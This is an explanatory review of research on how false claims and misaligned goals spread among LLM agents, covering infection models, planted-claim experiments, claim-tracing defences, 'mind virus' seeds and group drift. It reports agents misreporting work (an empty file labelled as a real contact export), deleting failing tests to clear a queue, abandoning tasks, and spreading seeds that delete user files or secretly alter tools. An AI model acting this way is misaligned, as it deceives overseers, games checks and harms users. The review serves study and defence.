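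Let $X_i(t)$ be 1 if agent $i$ has adopted the claim in round $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that it is 1. The **coverage** of the claim in a group of $n$ agents is the average of these probabilities:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(t).$$

Xie and colleagues define **false consensus** as coverage that rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds. A group can meet this definition without voting on or discussing the claim.

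Coverage is an average over both agents and runs, so a value of 0.5 can mean that half of the agents adopt the claim in every run, or that all of them adopt it in half of the runs and none do in the rest. In the second case, no agent is left to object in the runs where the claim spreads.

### From one link to the whole group

Xie and colleagues model the spread of a false claim much like that of an infection. $\beta$ is the probability per round that an agent that has adopted the claim passes it on to an agent that reads its output. $\delta$ is the probability per round that an agent drops the claim because it checks the claim, corrects itself or forgets.

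Take agent $i$ and one agent $j$ whose output it reads. Since $j$ has adopted the claim with probability $s_j$, this link passes the claim on with probability $\beta s_j$ and fails to do so with probability $1 - \beta s_j$. If the links work independently, the probability that all of them fail is the product of these terms. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$f_i(t) = 1 - \prod_{j \in N(i)} \bigl(1 - \beta s_j(t)\bigr),$$

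where $N(i)$ is the set of agents that $i$ reads. Agents that have already adopted the claim keep it with probability $1-\delta$, and only the others can newly adopt it, so

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1 - s_i(t)\bigr)\,f_i(t).$$

To see whether a small error grows, suppose that all the $s_i$ are close to zero. Then $1 - s_i$ is almost 1, and $f_i$ is almost exactly $\beta$ times the sum of the $s_j$. Let $A$ be the matrix with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if agent $i$ reads agent $j$, and 0 otherwise. The update becomes

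$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \bigl((1-\delta)I + \beta A\bigr)\,\mathbf{s}(t).$$

Multiplying by the same matrix again and again makes the numbers grow, in the long run, by a factor of $1 - \delta + \beta\rho(A)$ per round, where $\rho(A)$ is the **spectral radius** of $A$. This factor is greater than 1 if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta.$$

The spectral radius measures how strongly a pattern of links multiplies what passes through it. It can be calculated by giving every agent the number 1 and, in each round, replacing each agent's number with the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads. The spectral radius is the factor by which the numbers grow per round in the long run. In a mesh of five, every agent reads four others, so the numbers grow by a factor of 4. In a star with a hub and four workers, the numbers quadruple every two rounds, which is a factor of 2 per round. In a one-way chain of five,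 the first agent reads nobody, so its number drops to 0 after one round. The second agent's number drops to 0 a round later, and after five rounds all the numbers are 0, so the spectral radius is 0. Any pattern of links that contains a loop has a spectral radius of at least 1.

### Five agents in a mesh

Xie and colleagues' best fit for a mesh of five agents was $\beta = 0.37$ and $\delta = 0.025$. The product $0.37 \times 4 = 1.48$ is far above 0.025, so a claim should spread.

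Suppose that one agent starts with the claim, so coverage is 0.20. After one round, that agent still holds it with probability 0.975. Each of the other four reads one agent that has adopted the claim and three that haven't, so it adopts the claim with probability 0.37. Coverage is now

$$\frac{0.975 + 4 \times 0.37}{5} \approx 0.49.$$

In the second round, the four also expose each other. Each of them now holds the claim with probability

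$$0.975 \times 0.37 + 0.63 \times \bigl[1 - (1 - 0.37 \times 0.975)(1 - 0.37 \times 0.37)^3\bigr] \approx 0.73,$$

and the first agent does so with probability 0.96, which gives a coverage of about 0.78. A third round raises it to 0.92.

These figures illustrate the model and are not measurements. To fit the curves, Xie and colleagues started all five agents at the same probability, the average they had observed after the first round, so they never fitted the model to a claim spreading from a single agent.

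The "claim" was also a random codeword with no meaning, and an agent counted as infected if its output contained the codeword. So these values of $\beta$ describe how often agents repeat a string, which isn't adoption by Xie and colleagues' own definition. Agents also had no reason to correct the codeword, since it couldn't be false, and that probably explains why $\delta$ was so close to zero. The fit is therefore very weak evidence of how readily agents recover from an actual error.

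The researchers later fitted the model to logs of real false claims, but it matched them much less closely. Its typical error was about 17 percentage points, compared with roughly 3 to 7 for the codeword.

### A chain with a spectral radius of zero

By this condition, a one-way chain, the simplest topology, should never amplify anything, because its spectral radius is 0 and $\beta\rho(A)$ therefore can't exceed $\delta$. Yet the codeword reached 92% coverage in Xie and colleagues' "layered" setting, which their appendix defines as a one-way chain.

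The table compares the four topologies tested, with 20 trials of five rounds each. The spectral radii follow from the definitions of the graphs.

| Topology (five agents) | Spectral radius | Fitted $\beta$ | Fitted $\delta$ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with random backward links | 1 to 1.73 (0 if none were drawn) | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
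| Mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The spectral radius describes growth over many rounds, but a claim needs only four rounds to travel down a chain of five agents. When the full model starts with the claim at the first agent and uses the chain's fitted values, coverage rises from 0.20 to 0.38, 0.57, 0.75 and then 0.93. So the equation behind the threshold itself predicts that nearly every agent adopts the claim.

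The threshold correctly predicts what happens in the very long run. Nobody writes to the first agent, so once it drops the claim, it can't get it back. The second agent can then lose the claim for good too. But with $\delta = 0.005$, the first agent holds the claim for 200 rounds on average, and few jobs last that long.

A group below the threshold isn't necessarily safe, and being above it doesn't predict how far a false claim gets before the job ends. Any topology with a loop has a spectral radius of at least 1, so with $\delta$ at 0.025 or less, almost any tendency to repeat a peer's output puts the group above the threshold. In the fit to real false claims, groups built with the CrewAI framework (a hub and three workers) had $\beta\rho(A) \approx 0.38$, or 19 times $\delta$, but the claim reached the final result in only 42% of their runs. Xie and colleagues describe the threshold as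 a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

For a short job, it makes more sense to calculate directly how far a claim spreads. If each agent in a chain writes once and passes the claim on with probability $\beta$, the claim survives $k$ links with probability $\beta^k$. At $\beta = 0.92$ it survives four links 72% of the time, and at $\beta = 0.5$ only 6% of the time.

It is also odd that $\beta$ is 0.92 in the chain and 0.37 in the mesh. If it measured how readily an agent repeats what it reads, it shouldn't depend so much on the pattern of links. One possible reason is that the links aren't independent. An agent that ignores a codeword from one peer may well ignore it from four, which would lower the fitted $\beta$.

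### Where the claim comes from

Xie and colleagues then tested six existing frameworks with a meaningful false claim, an outdated notice about where to find some data. They put it into the instructions of the first agent or the hub. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the claim, even though the groups included reviewers.

Agents are supposed to trust their instructions, so a false claim that starts there has an advantage. In a second experiment, the claim arrived as an ordinary message instead. The groups worked on data analysis, competition mathematics and science questions, with 60 runs for each combination of framework, type of task and form of the claim. A run counted as infected if its final result contained or relied on the false claim.

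A plainly worded false claim mostly failed. It infected few or no results in nearly all settings, and the clear exception was MetaGPT on the mathematics problems, with 46.7%. Two disguised forms did far better:

| Framework | Topology | Claim in instructions: agents that adopted it | Disguised claim in a message: infected results |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 89% | 85–100% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% | 77–100% |
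| AutoGen | Mesh | 100% | 95–100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 100% | 98–100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 100% | 32–52% |
| LangGraph | Star | 100% | 98–100% |

In most of these groups, almost no results were infected when the claim was stated plainly and almost all were when it was disguised, even though the topology stayed the same. Topology also doesn't explain why CrewAI did so much better than LangGraph, since both are stars. The results suggest that $\beta$ depends heavily on how credible a claim looks to its reader. The plain claim's failure to spread is some reassurance for groups without an attacker, though an honest mistake may look more like the disguised claims, because an agent that misreads a log usually reports its conclusion in the same tone as a correct one.

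In the two star-shaped groups, a claim planted at the hub reached 100% of agents, while one planted at a worker led to an infection rate of 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. Xie and colleagues conclude that the hub stops most of what comes from a worker. That may be true, but these groups had four agents, so coverage would have been 25% even if only that worker had adopted the claim. If the published rates measure coverage, the worker itself often didn't adopt the claim. In LangGraph, the hub chooses which worker acts next, and it may not have called on that worker at all.

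Xie and colleagues also argue that errors get harder to correct as work builds on them. As evidence, they report that the number of rounds affected before an intervention rose from 1.0 when it came at step 2 to 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. But this number would rise even if a late correction worked as well as an early one. A better test would record how often a group gives up the claim after a correction at each step.

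### Tracing claims and sending them back

As a defence, Xie and colleagues put a program between the agents. It leaves the topology alone and processes every message before delivery:

1. A language model splits the message into single claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with a graph of claims that the program has already confirmed. The graph also records where each claim came from and which claims depend on it.
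3. Claims that follow from confirmed ones pass. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the program returns the message to its sender with the evidence and asks for a rewrite.
4. For all remaining claims, the operator chooses a mode. "Speed" forwards them with a tag that marks them as uncertain, "Balanced" checks only those from influential agents such as the hub, and "Strict" checks all of them.

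The checks use a knowledge base and a language model, GPT-4o-mini. If a sender keeps repeating a rejected claim, the program eventually removes the claim and sends the rest of the message, so the exchange can't go on forever.

The researchers compared this with three simpler defences, using one framework for each topology. In self-reflection, each agent rechecks its own message before sending it. AGrail blocks whole messages that it classifies as unsafe. A control-flow guard checks only which agent passes work to which. The table shows averages over plain and disguised claims.

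| Defence | Result not infected | Result usable and not infected | Tokens per safe run | Seconds per safe run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Tracing, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Tracing, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Tracing, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

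The second column is more useful, because AGrail and the control-flow guard avoided most infections but usually didn't produce a usable result. The token figures cover only the runs that ended well. Self-reflection has the lowest figure, but if failed runs use about as many tokens, it needs about 40,000 for each usable result, while Speed needs only 24,000. Strict uses almost twice as many tokens as Balanced for a gain of two points.

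In LangGraph, the defence was weaker against the two disguised forms than its averages suggest. Speed mode kept only 58% of results clean against one form, and none of the three modes got above 77% against the other. Some of the lead over other defences may come from the knowledge base, which Xie and colleagues built themselves. A group working on a private code repository has no such reference for most of its claims.

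Xie and colleagues also switched off parts of the defence. When the program still examined claims but no longer blocked or returned them, the defence barely helped. Only 3.1% of results stayed clean, compared with 2.2% without any defence, and the program used nearly five times as many tokens.

There is little evidence for choosing a small model for step 2. The small model approved 2.3% of the claims that didn't follow from the evidence, while GPT-4o-mini approved 20.5%. The published percentages fit a test set of 52 claims, so the difference is between one wrong approval and nine.

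With the defence on in LangGraph, the fitted $\beta$ fell from 0.42 to between 0.04 and 0.07, and final coverage from 80% to between 4% and 18%. These groups were still above the threshold for growth, because the fitted $\delta$ was zero. The defence evidently slowed the claim enough that the job ended before it spread widely.

### Chains in which errors shrink

Xie and colleagues planted one claim and followed it, whereas Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, let agents make their own mistakes. In 500 runs, chains of two or three agents answered questions on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the original question and all earlier answers before writing its own.

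For every answer, the researchers extracted the single claims and gave each a score from 0 (supported) to 1 (unsupported), based on its similarity to reference facts and the verdict of a language model. The average is the answer's hallucination score $H$. Their amplification factor for a chain of $L$ agents is

$$\mathcal{A}_L = \frac{H(\text{last answer})}{H(\text{first answer})},$$

so a value below 1 means that errors shrank. (Kim and colleagues' error-amplification factors measure something else, namely extra work.) The score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in chains of two and from 0.422 to 0.272 in chains of three, which gives factors of 0.84 and 0.64.

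Much of this drop comes from the choice of models. The published averages show that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. For instance, the third agents' average score matches LLaMA's overall average to six decimal places. So the last answers may have scored better simply because LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims.

A further test with all six orders of the three models helps to separate the two explanations:

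| Last model in the chain | Final hallucination score in the two possible orders |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.263 and 0.271 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 and 0.304 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 and 0.338 |

The last model clearly matters. But GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it was last in the chain and 0.418 when it was first, so it seemed to benefit from reading the earlier answers. The table omits the scores of the first answers, so we can't tell whether errors shrank in every order. Jamshidi and colleagues write that in one chain that began with LLaMA, "later rewriting increases hallucination".

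A lower hallucination score also doesn't guarantee a more accurate answer. Factual accuracy, measured separately, fell slightly along the chain, from 0.789 to 0.769 with three agents. A single agent working alone did better, at 0.792, and one that could look up documents reached 0.815. An agent can lower its hallucination score by leaving out a doubtful claim or making it vaguer, but it may also lose correct details.

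The researchers also matched claims between consecutive answers to see how they changed. The next agent corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, deleted 11.4%, kept 21.3% as they were, and made 7.3% worse. The remaining 5.4% were mostly true claims that the next agent distorted or removed. So 28.6% of the claims were passed on unchanged or made worse, far below the codeword's $\beta$ of 0.92. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because an agent may repeat an error it would have made anyway.

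Jamshidi and colleagues include runs in their design that follow a planted error through these chains, which would have allowed a direct comparison. They also include chains of five and seven agents, but report no results for either set of runs.

### Contamination that surfaced late

Wang tracked planted content along a chain of four agents: a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator. All four were GPT-4o-mini, with different instructions and separate contexts. Wang contaminated only the planner, and a language model judged whether each agent's output reflected the planted content. In 100 runs without any defence, the planner's output reflected it in 40 runs, the executor's in 47, the specialist's in 72 and the validator's in 75.

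Wang describes this as contamination growing by a factor of 1.9 along the pipeline, but the other published counts suggest a somewhat different pattern. All four agents were contaminated in 39 runs, so when the content appeared in the planner's output, it almost always reached every agent. In another 36 runs, the validator was contaminated but at least one earlier agent wasn't, and in at least 35 of those the planner's output had looked clean.

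The content must have been present but not visible in these runs. It may have travelled in shared tool settings, or been a preference that affected agents only when they had to recommend something. This is worrying in practice because someone who inspected the planner's output would have missed it, but it differs from an error that more and more agents come to believe.

The 75% isn't a rate for false claims alone, because the planted content also included preferences, styles and instructions. The 100 runs consist of five scenarios, each run 20 times at a temperature of zero. Repetitions in Wang's other experiments nearly always gave the same result, so the planner's 40 runs could be all the repetitions of two scenarios.

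In a second set of 100 runs, an outside check at every boundary between agents reduced contamination of the final output from 75% to zero. The check compared outputs with reference answers produced before the contamination. A real group wouldn't have these answers, so Wang treats the result as an upper limit. When the same model checked an answer in a fresh context without references, contamination fell by 20% to 79% across eight models. Asking a model to check itself within the contaminated context was unreliable. It made no difference for GPT-4o-mini, and contamination rose from 70% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4, although with 20 runs each the rise may be due to chance.

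### What the next agent can check

The three studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they gave the receiving agents very different chances to notice an error. Jamshidi and colleagues' agents could see the original question, knew most of the subject from training, and were asked to rewrite the answer. Agents in a pipeline usually build on what they receive, and they couldn't have learned in training where a company keeps its data.

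Wang's tests of single models over longer conversations partly support this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini rejected false facts that contradicted their training, such as Lyon being the capital of France. A planted preference, which has no correct answer, persisted in every model tested. But two Qwen models adopted the false facts after the first turn and still held them at turn 20, so having learned the right answer in training doesn't guarantee that a model will keep giving it. D's note is harder to reject than a false fact about France, because training doesn't cover whether a test in this repository is faulty. But an agent could run the test, and the group would recover if even one agent did so and deleted the note.

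In the model, more links between agents also give a claim more routes to each agent, and loops can return it to an agent that had already dropped it. No experiment has varied all these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

The format agents use to pass on their work may also affect how errors spread. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists free text as a risk factor because it offers more ways to phrase an error that looks valid. In the paper's example, a chatbot asks a booking agent in plain words for a flight to a conference, but doesn't give the departure airport or the class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys an expensive ticket from the wrong city. A form with a field for each detail would have shown that both were missing, and the booking agent could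 have asked for them.

Reid and colleagues rate such forms among the most effective measures against spreading errors. A form catches missing or wrongly formatted entries, but it accepts a false value of the right type. Even if the repository's notes file had included a field for each test's status, D would still have entered "faulty". A field for the evidence would help more, because readers could see whether D had rerun the test or only read a log.

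A false claim can gain apparent evidence as it spreads, as happened in the AI Village in mid-2025. While four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file labelled as an export of the 93 contacts instead of reporting that there was no list. Agents that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. They searched for the contacts for four days, although people repeatedly told them that the list didn't exist, and each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before a human ended it.

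Using models from more than one company didn't prevent the claim from spreading among these four agents. Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created each shared file and on what evidence. With such a record, the agents could have seen that Sonnet made the file itself after o3 asked for it, and that the file never contained an address.

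## How one drifted agent changes the conduct of others

The four agents that searched for 93 nonexistent contacts had a false belief, but they were still trying to organise their event. One agent can also change what the others try to do. If D writes in the notes file that deleting the failing tests is the quickest way to clear the queue, the others can start doing the same without believing anything false, because deleting a test does clear it from the queue.

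### What drift is and where it comes from

An agent has **drifted** if its goals or conduct have moved away from its instructions, whatever the cause. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, measure changes of this kind with yes-or-no questions about traits such as agreeableness. If $y_d(t)$ is the share of questions about trait $d$ to which the agent gives the matching answer at time $t$, the change in that trait is

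$$\Delta_d = y_d(t) - y_d(0).$$

The formula compares an agent with its own starting point, so someone has to judge whether the change moved it closer to its instructions or further from them. It also measures the agent's answers, which may differ from its actions.

Drift has at least four sources:

- **Long contexts.** Models tend to pay less attention to their instructions as a conversation grows. Chang and colleagues, citing earlier work, call this attention decay.
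- **Accumulated memory.** If an agent's own notes give it a new purpose, its next session begins with that purpose.
- **Training.** The reasoner that learned to return blank replies to its planner had drifted in this way.
- **A changed instruction.** Someone may edit the text that defines an agent's task. Most experiments create drift like this because they need a known starting point. Strictly speaking, the edited agent obeys its instructions, but these no longer fit the group's task.

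*Agent Drift* (2026) proposes a twelve-component index of drift. Its figures come from simulation and theoretical modelling, so they don't show how often or how fast running systems drift.

### Spread, common cause and interaction

Suppose all five agents in the repository are deleting tests. D may have started it and the others copied D, which is **spread**. All five may have received the same bad instruction or impossible task, which is a **common cause**. Or their exchanges may have led them to it, even though no agent began with the habit and nothing outside the group pushed them toward it. This is drift from **interaction** alone.

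An experimenter can separate these by measuring the same conduct under different conditions. Let $m_0$ be the rate at which ordinary agents delete tests before any suspected outside cause is present. Let $m(c,s)$ be their rate once it is present, where $c$ is 1 if the agents can communicate and $s$ is 1 if the group contains a drifted agent, whose own conduct doesn't count. Then

$$m(1,1) - m_0 = \underbrace{m(0,0) - m_0}_{\text{common cause}} + \underbrace{m(1,0) - m(0,0)}_{\text{interaction}} + \underbrace{m(1,1) - m(1,0)}_{\text{spread}}.$$

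The infection model with $\beta$ and $\delta$ covers only the last term. The terms can also depend on each other, since agents with impossible tasks may be much more likely to copy a peer that cheats. The final state, $m(1,1)$, doesn't by itself show how much each term contributed.

### Six coding agents, one of them seeded

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to make goals spread between agents. It uses "mind virus" for an idea or goal that leads an agent to pass it on after adopting it. Some of the researchers are from Anthropic and its fellowship programme.

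In the first experiment, six agents shared a workspace and a queue of coding tasks, and each ran for 30 turns. Five had ordinary instructions. The sixth, the seed, had instructions that gave it an ideology and a drive to spread that ideology. It could only send private messages, so it couldn't plant files itself. Of the four ideologies, two were mostly benign (the welfare of whales and the moral status of AI systems) and two were harmful (world dominance for one country and the rule of AI systems over humans).

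The researchers had a language model produce variants of the seed's instructions, tested how well each variant spread, and repeated this with the results as feedback. The experiment therefore shows what a seed can do after selection for spreading, but not how often an agent that drifts by accident would change its peers' behavior.

At the end of a run, the program warned the agents that it was about to wipe their contexts and gave them one more turn to write in their memory files. Another language model then scored each file from 0 to 3, and an agent counted as infected only if its file clearly advocated the ideology (a score of 3).

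This measure can miss infections. DeepSeek V3.2 wasn't counted as infected with the AI-welfare ideology because it didn't write to its memory file, which Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute mainly to limited ability. The measure could also overcount, since an agent that has spent most of its turns answering messages about whales will write about them. Requiring clear advocacy reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The researchers also tried scoring the full logs and questioning the agents afterwards, but found both too noisy.

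The ideology of AI rule spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The benign ideologies spread much more widely, including among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5.

Infection changed how agents behaved. A Haiku group with the whale ideology began writing software to translate whale sounds. Agents in a Gemini group with the ideology of AI rule abandoned their tasks and wrote manifestos. Seriously harmful actions were rare. In just 1 of 20 trials, agents went as far as sending commands to the cloud service that hosted them. Agents with harmful ideologies often discussed converting or "purging" members that hadn't joined. Some of these discussions were between two agents that had both started with ordinary instructions, so the hostility had spread beyond conversations with the seed.

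Far fewer agents became infected when the seed could write to only one of the other five, which could then write to the rest, than when it could write to all five. An obvious reason is that the researchers had selected the seeds in the arrangement where they could write to everyone. There, a seed does well if it is persuasive itself, even if the agents it converts persuade nobody. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the seed did much of the spreading directly. The coding experiment therefore mainly shows that one persistent agent can persuade five others, which is weaker than showing that a goal can keep spreading without the agent that introduced it.

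### Brief encounters with wiped contexts

Their second experiment tests that stronger claim. Two agents exchange messages for a few turns, and then the program wipes their contexts, so anything they learned survives only in their files. The most important file is `SOUL.md`, because the program loads it into the agent's instructions at the start of every session. The researchers put a seed into the first agent's `SOUL.md` and let that agent meet several others. The newly infected agents then meet fresh ones, and so on, for up to ten generations when the seed is an ideology.

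If an infected agent passes the seed on in a fraction $p$ of its encounters and meets $c$ others, it infects $cp$ of them on average. The number of infected agents grows if

$$c\,p > 1,$$

i.e. if each meets more than $1/p$ others. The table shows how encounters went for seeds that told agents to carry out a specific action:

| Where the infected agent kept the seed | Share of encounters | Other agent infected | Failed because of the infected agent | Failed because of the other agent |
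|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, seeded by the researchers | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| In `SOUL.md` | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| In another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Excluding the first agent's encounters, about half of encounters led to a new infection ($0.88 \times 0.55 + 0.12 \times 0.17 \approx 0.50$), so a seed would spread to a growing number of agents if each agent met more than two others. Where an agent stored the seed mattered mainly because agents often missed or ignored instructions in ordinary files and never raised the subject. Excluding failures caused by the infected agent, the success rates are much closer, at 71% for seeds in `SOUL.md` and 55% for seeds in other files.

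The ideologies often lost their content as they spread. One seed began with the rights of AI systems and ended as a general promise that each agent would treat the next one as real. Another began as an argument for American dominance, but after several generations the agents were passing on a remark about their dependence on Linux and a common type of processor. Only seeds that got agents to copy text exactly tended to keep their meaning. The infection rate didn't fall as the meaning faded. An agent counted as infected if its files contained material it was likely to pass on, even if little of the original goal remained.

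The researchers also tested four seeds that demanded an action: creating a text file that advertises a cryptocurrency, secretly altering a programming tool, deleting a user's files, and running an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents and among Gemini 3 Flash agents. A fifth seed, meant to steal secrets, failed completely on Haiku but had some success on Gemini.

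GPT-5.4 resisted the ideology of AI rule in the coding team, but here it was about as susceptible as Haiku, so a model's resistance to one kind of seed is poor evidence that it will resist another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put the seed in its own `SOUL.md`, it removed the text and warned the agent it met. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, but less so when its `SOUL.md` was otherwise empty. All of these models now have newer successors.

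### Idle agents and a short warning

In the chain experiment, agents with an empty `SOUL.md` and no task were more susceptible than agents with work to do. Judging from the logs, work slowed the spread mostly by distracting agents that were already infected, not by making agents harder to persuade. An infected agent that found project files in its workspace usually worked on the project and didn't mention the seed. A detailed personality didn't reliably protect agents either, and one agent instructed to talk like a pirate accepted a seed in pirate language.

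Agents were also more suspicious when their instructions said the conversation was on a social network. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a small imitation of Moltbook, a social network for agents, and their usual method failed to produce a seed that spread there through posts. They got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by combining a seed with a conventional computer virus. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to start such a spread but no sign of a very successful one.

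The most effective defence was a paragraph in `SOUL.md` that warned of "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves". It stopped nearly all infections, and the researchers couldn't evolve seeds that got past it. The warned agent often persuaded the infected one to rewrite its `SOUL.md`.

This is strong evidence for a simple defence against this threat, but the warning describes the seeds in the experiment very closely. Those seeds contained instructions to copy a message and pass it on, which agents can easily recognise after a warning. An agent might not connect the warning with a remark that deleting tests clears the queue, because the remark includes no request to repeat it. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk from mind viruses real but currently limited, and the failures on the imitation network support their view that it is limited for now.

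### Drift during ordinary play

Chang and colleagues looked for drift in agents that had received no message designed to spread. Three agents running the same model played five rounds of a game in which each could cooperate with or betray each of the others. Before every decision, they exchanged one short message. The researchers asked the agents the trait questions before and after the game.

In "uniform" groups, all three agents had the same default instructions, which called them competitive game players. In "mixed" groups, one had the default instructions, one was supposed to value honesty and the welfare of others, and one was supposed to win by any means, including lies. Chang and colleagues always measured an agent with the default instructions. The table averages the changes in their four antisocial traits, such as psychopathy and the belief that the end justifies the means, in percentage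 points:

| Model | Uniform group | Mixed group | Mixed, instructions repeated | Mixed, instructions repeated with reminders of traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +10.5 | +35.0 | +42.0 | +10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +13.5 | +22.8 | +33.5 | −2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.3 | +1.8 | +2.5 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −7.8 | −6.5 | +8.5 | −15.8 |

The uniform groups correspond to $m(1,0)$ and the mixed groups roughly to $m(1,1)$. The difference between them, which estimates spread, is 24.5 points for Llama and about 9 for DeepSeek, but less than 2 for the other two models. This estimate is approximate because a mixed group differs from a uniform one by a benevolent agent as well as a malicious one. If the benevolent agent had a good influence, the malicious agent's effect was larger than this difference.

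The changes in uniform groups could come from interaction or from the game itself, which rewards betrayal. Separating these causes would require questioning an agent that had played against a simple program or had only read the rules. The agents also answered with the game still in their contexts, so an agent that has just been betrayed twice may agree with a ruthless statement as part of playing the game and answer differently in its next task.

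Repeating the original instructions before every turn made the drift worse in all four models. If attention decay were the main cause, repetition should have reduced the drift by bringing the instructions back to the agent's attention. Chang and colleagues argue that the instructions leave out traits the model already had, such as agreeableness. A simpler explanation may be that the instructions began with "You are a competitive game player", so repeating them encouraged competition. Repeating an instruction to be careful and honest might have a different effect.

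The paper's remedy is to have the agent read statements that the model had agreed with before the game, such as one about treating people with kindness. This removed most of the drift, but the statements came from the same collection as the test questions. An agent that has just read that it believes in kindness will probably say so when asked, so the scores don't show how much its conduct improved.

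A trait may spread without any visible argument for it. Earlier research found that one model can pass a preference to another through training data that never mention it, an effect known as subliminal learning. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to agents that only exchange messages, and found that a bias can pass between them without either noticing. This would be harder to stop than the seeds in *Mind Viruses*, because a warning can't help an agent recognise a message that looks ordinary.

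### A biased group without a biased member

The hardest case to investigate is a group that becomes biased although none of its members was, because there is no seed or malicious player to find. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group Size Effects and Collective Misalignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, studied agents playing a simple coordination game that rewards them for making the same choice. Interaction could strengthen a bias that the agents already had, override it, or produce one that no agent showed alone. The effect also depended on the size of the group, but was not simply proportional to it.

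A small invented example shows how this is possible. An agent with no history picks option Q or option R with equal probability. Later it reacts to its last partner's choice. After seeing Q it picks Q 90% of the time, and after seeing R it picks R 80% of the time. If a share $m$ of the group's choices are Q, the next share is

$$0.9\,m + 0.2\,(1-m) = 0.2 + 0.7\,m,$$

and this settles at $m = 0.2/0.3 \approx 0.67$. The group picks Q two thirds of the time, although each agent alone would pick it half of the time.

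The bias in this group lies in how every agent responds to its peers, not in one agent that drifted and led the others astray. Removing a member or replacing it with a fresh copy therefore doesn't help. Testing an agent without any history can't reveal the bias. Showing a single agent an invented history of partners' choices would reveal it in this example, but real histories are more complicated.

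### A minority that never changes its mind

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, measured the effects of interaction and of misaligned members in the same group. Twelve copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, played security analysts who could escalate an alert for human review or dismiss it. They met in random pairs and remembered their last five encounters. The instructions rewarded agents for matching their partner, so the experiment tests which choice they conform to, not whether they conform of their own accord.

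Two of the alerts were almost identical, but one unimportant record was missing in the first and had arrived and matched in the second. Single agents dismissed the two at similar rates, with a gap of 0.043. In groups whose agents recorded only each other's choices, the gap grew to 0.28 and the other alert became the one dismissed more often.

After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced $k$ of the twelve agents with attackers that always chose to dismiss. They forecast the result from the honest rounds alone. If honest agents dismiss at rate $m$, the share of dismissals an agent sees is roughly

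$$\phi = \frac{(12-k)\,m + k}{12}.$$

The honest rounds had shown how often an agent dismisses after seeing 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 dismissals in its memory. Call these rates $g(0), \dots, g(5)$. The forecast is the value of $m$ that reproduces itself:

$$m = \sum_{d=0}^{5} \binom{5}{d}\,\phi^d (1-\phi)^{5-d}\, g(d).$$

| Attackers among the twelve | Forecast rate of dismissal | Measured rate among honest agents |
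|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.606 |
| 4 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.685 |

The forecasts were very close, but Magistrali and Shani point out that guessing 0.65 every time would also have met their criterion for success, an error of at most 0.05. The same forecasting method was also accurate to within 0.05 for groups of 24 and 48, though it tended to predict slightly too many dismissals.

The forecasts also allow a rough comparison of the effects of interaction and spread. Extending them back to zero attackers gives a rate of about 0.54. A single agent's rate for this alert was 0.34, or about 0.29 adjusted to the groups' temperature. Interaction seems to have added about 0.25, while five attackers added only about 0.15. These are estimates from one borderline alert, which it was arguably reasonable to dismiss. They suggest that testing single agents and then worrying only about infiltration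 would have missed the larger effect.

Magistrali and Shani use "capture" to mean that at least 75% of the honest agents have dismissed the alert in their latest decision for three rounds in a row. With six attackers, the forecast average is about 70%, but random variation can still push the group over the threshold. If six honest agents each dismissed the alert independently with probability 70%, at least five of them would do so in 42% of rounds.

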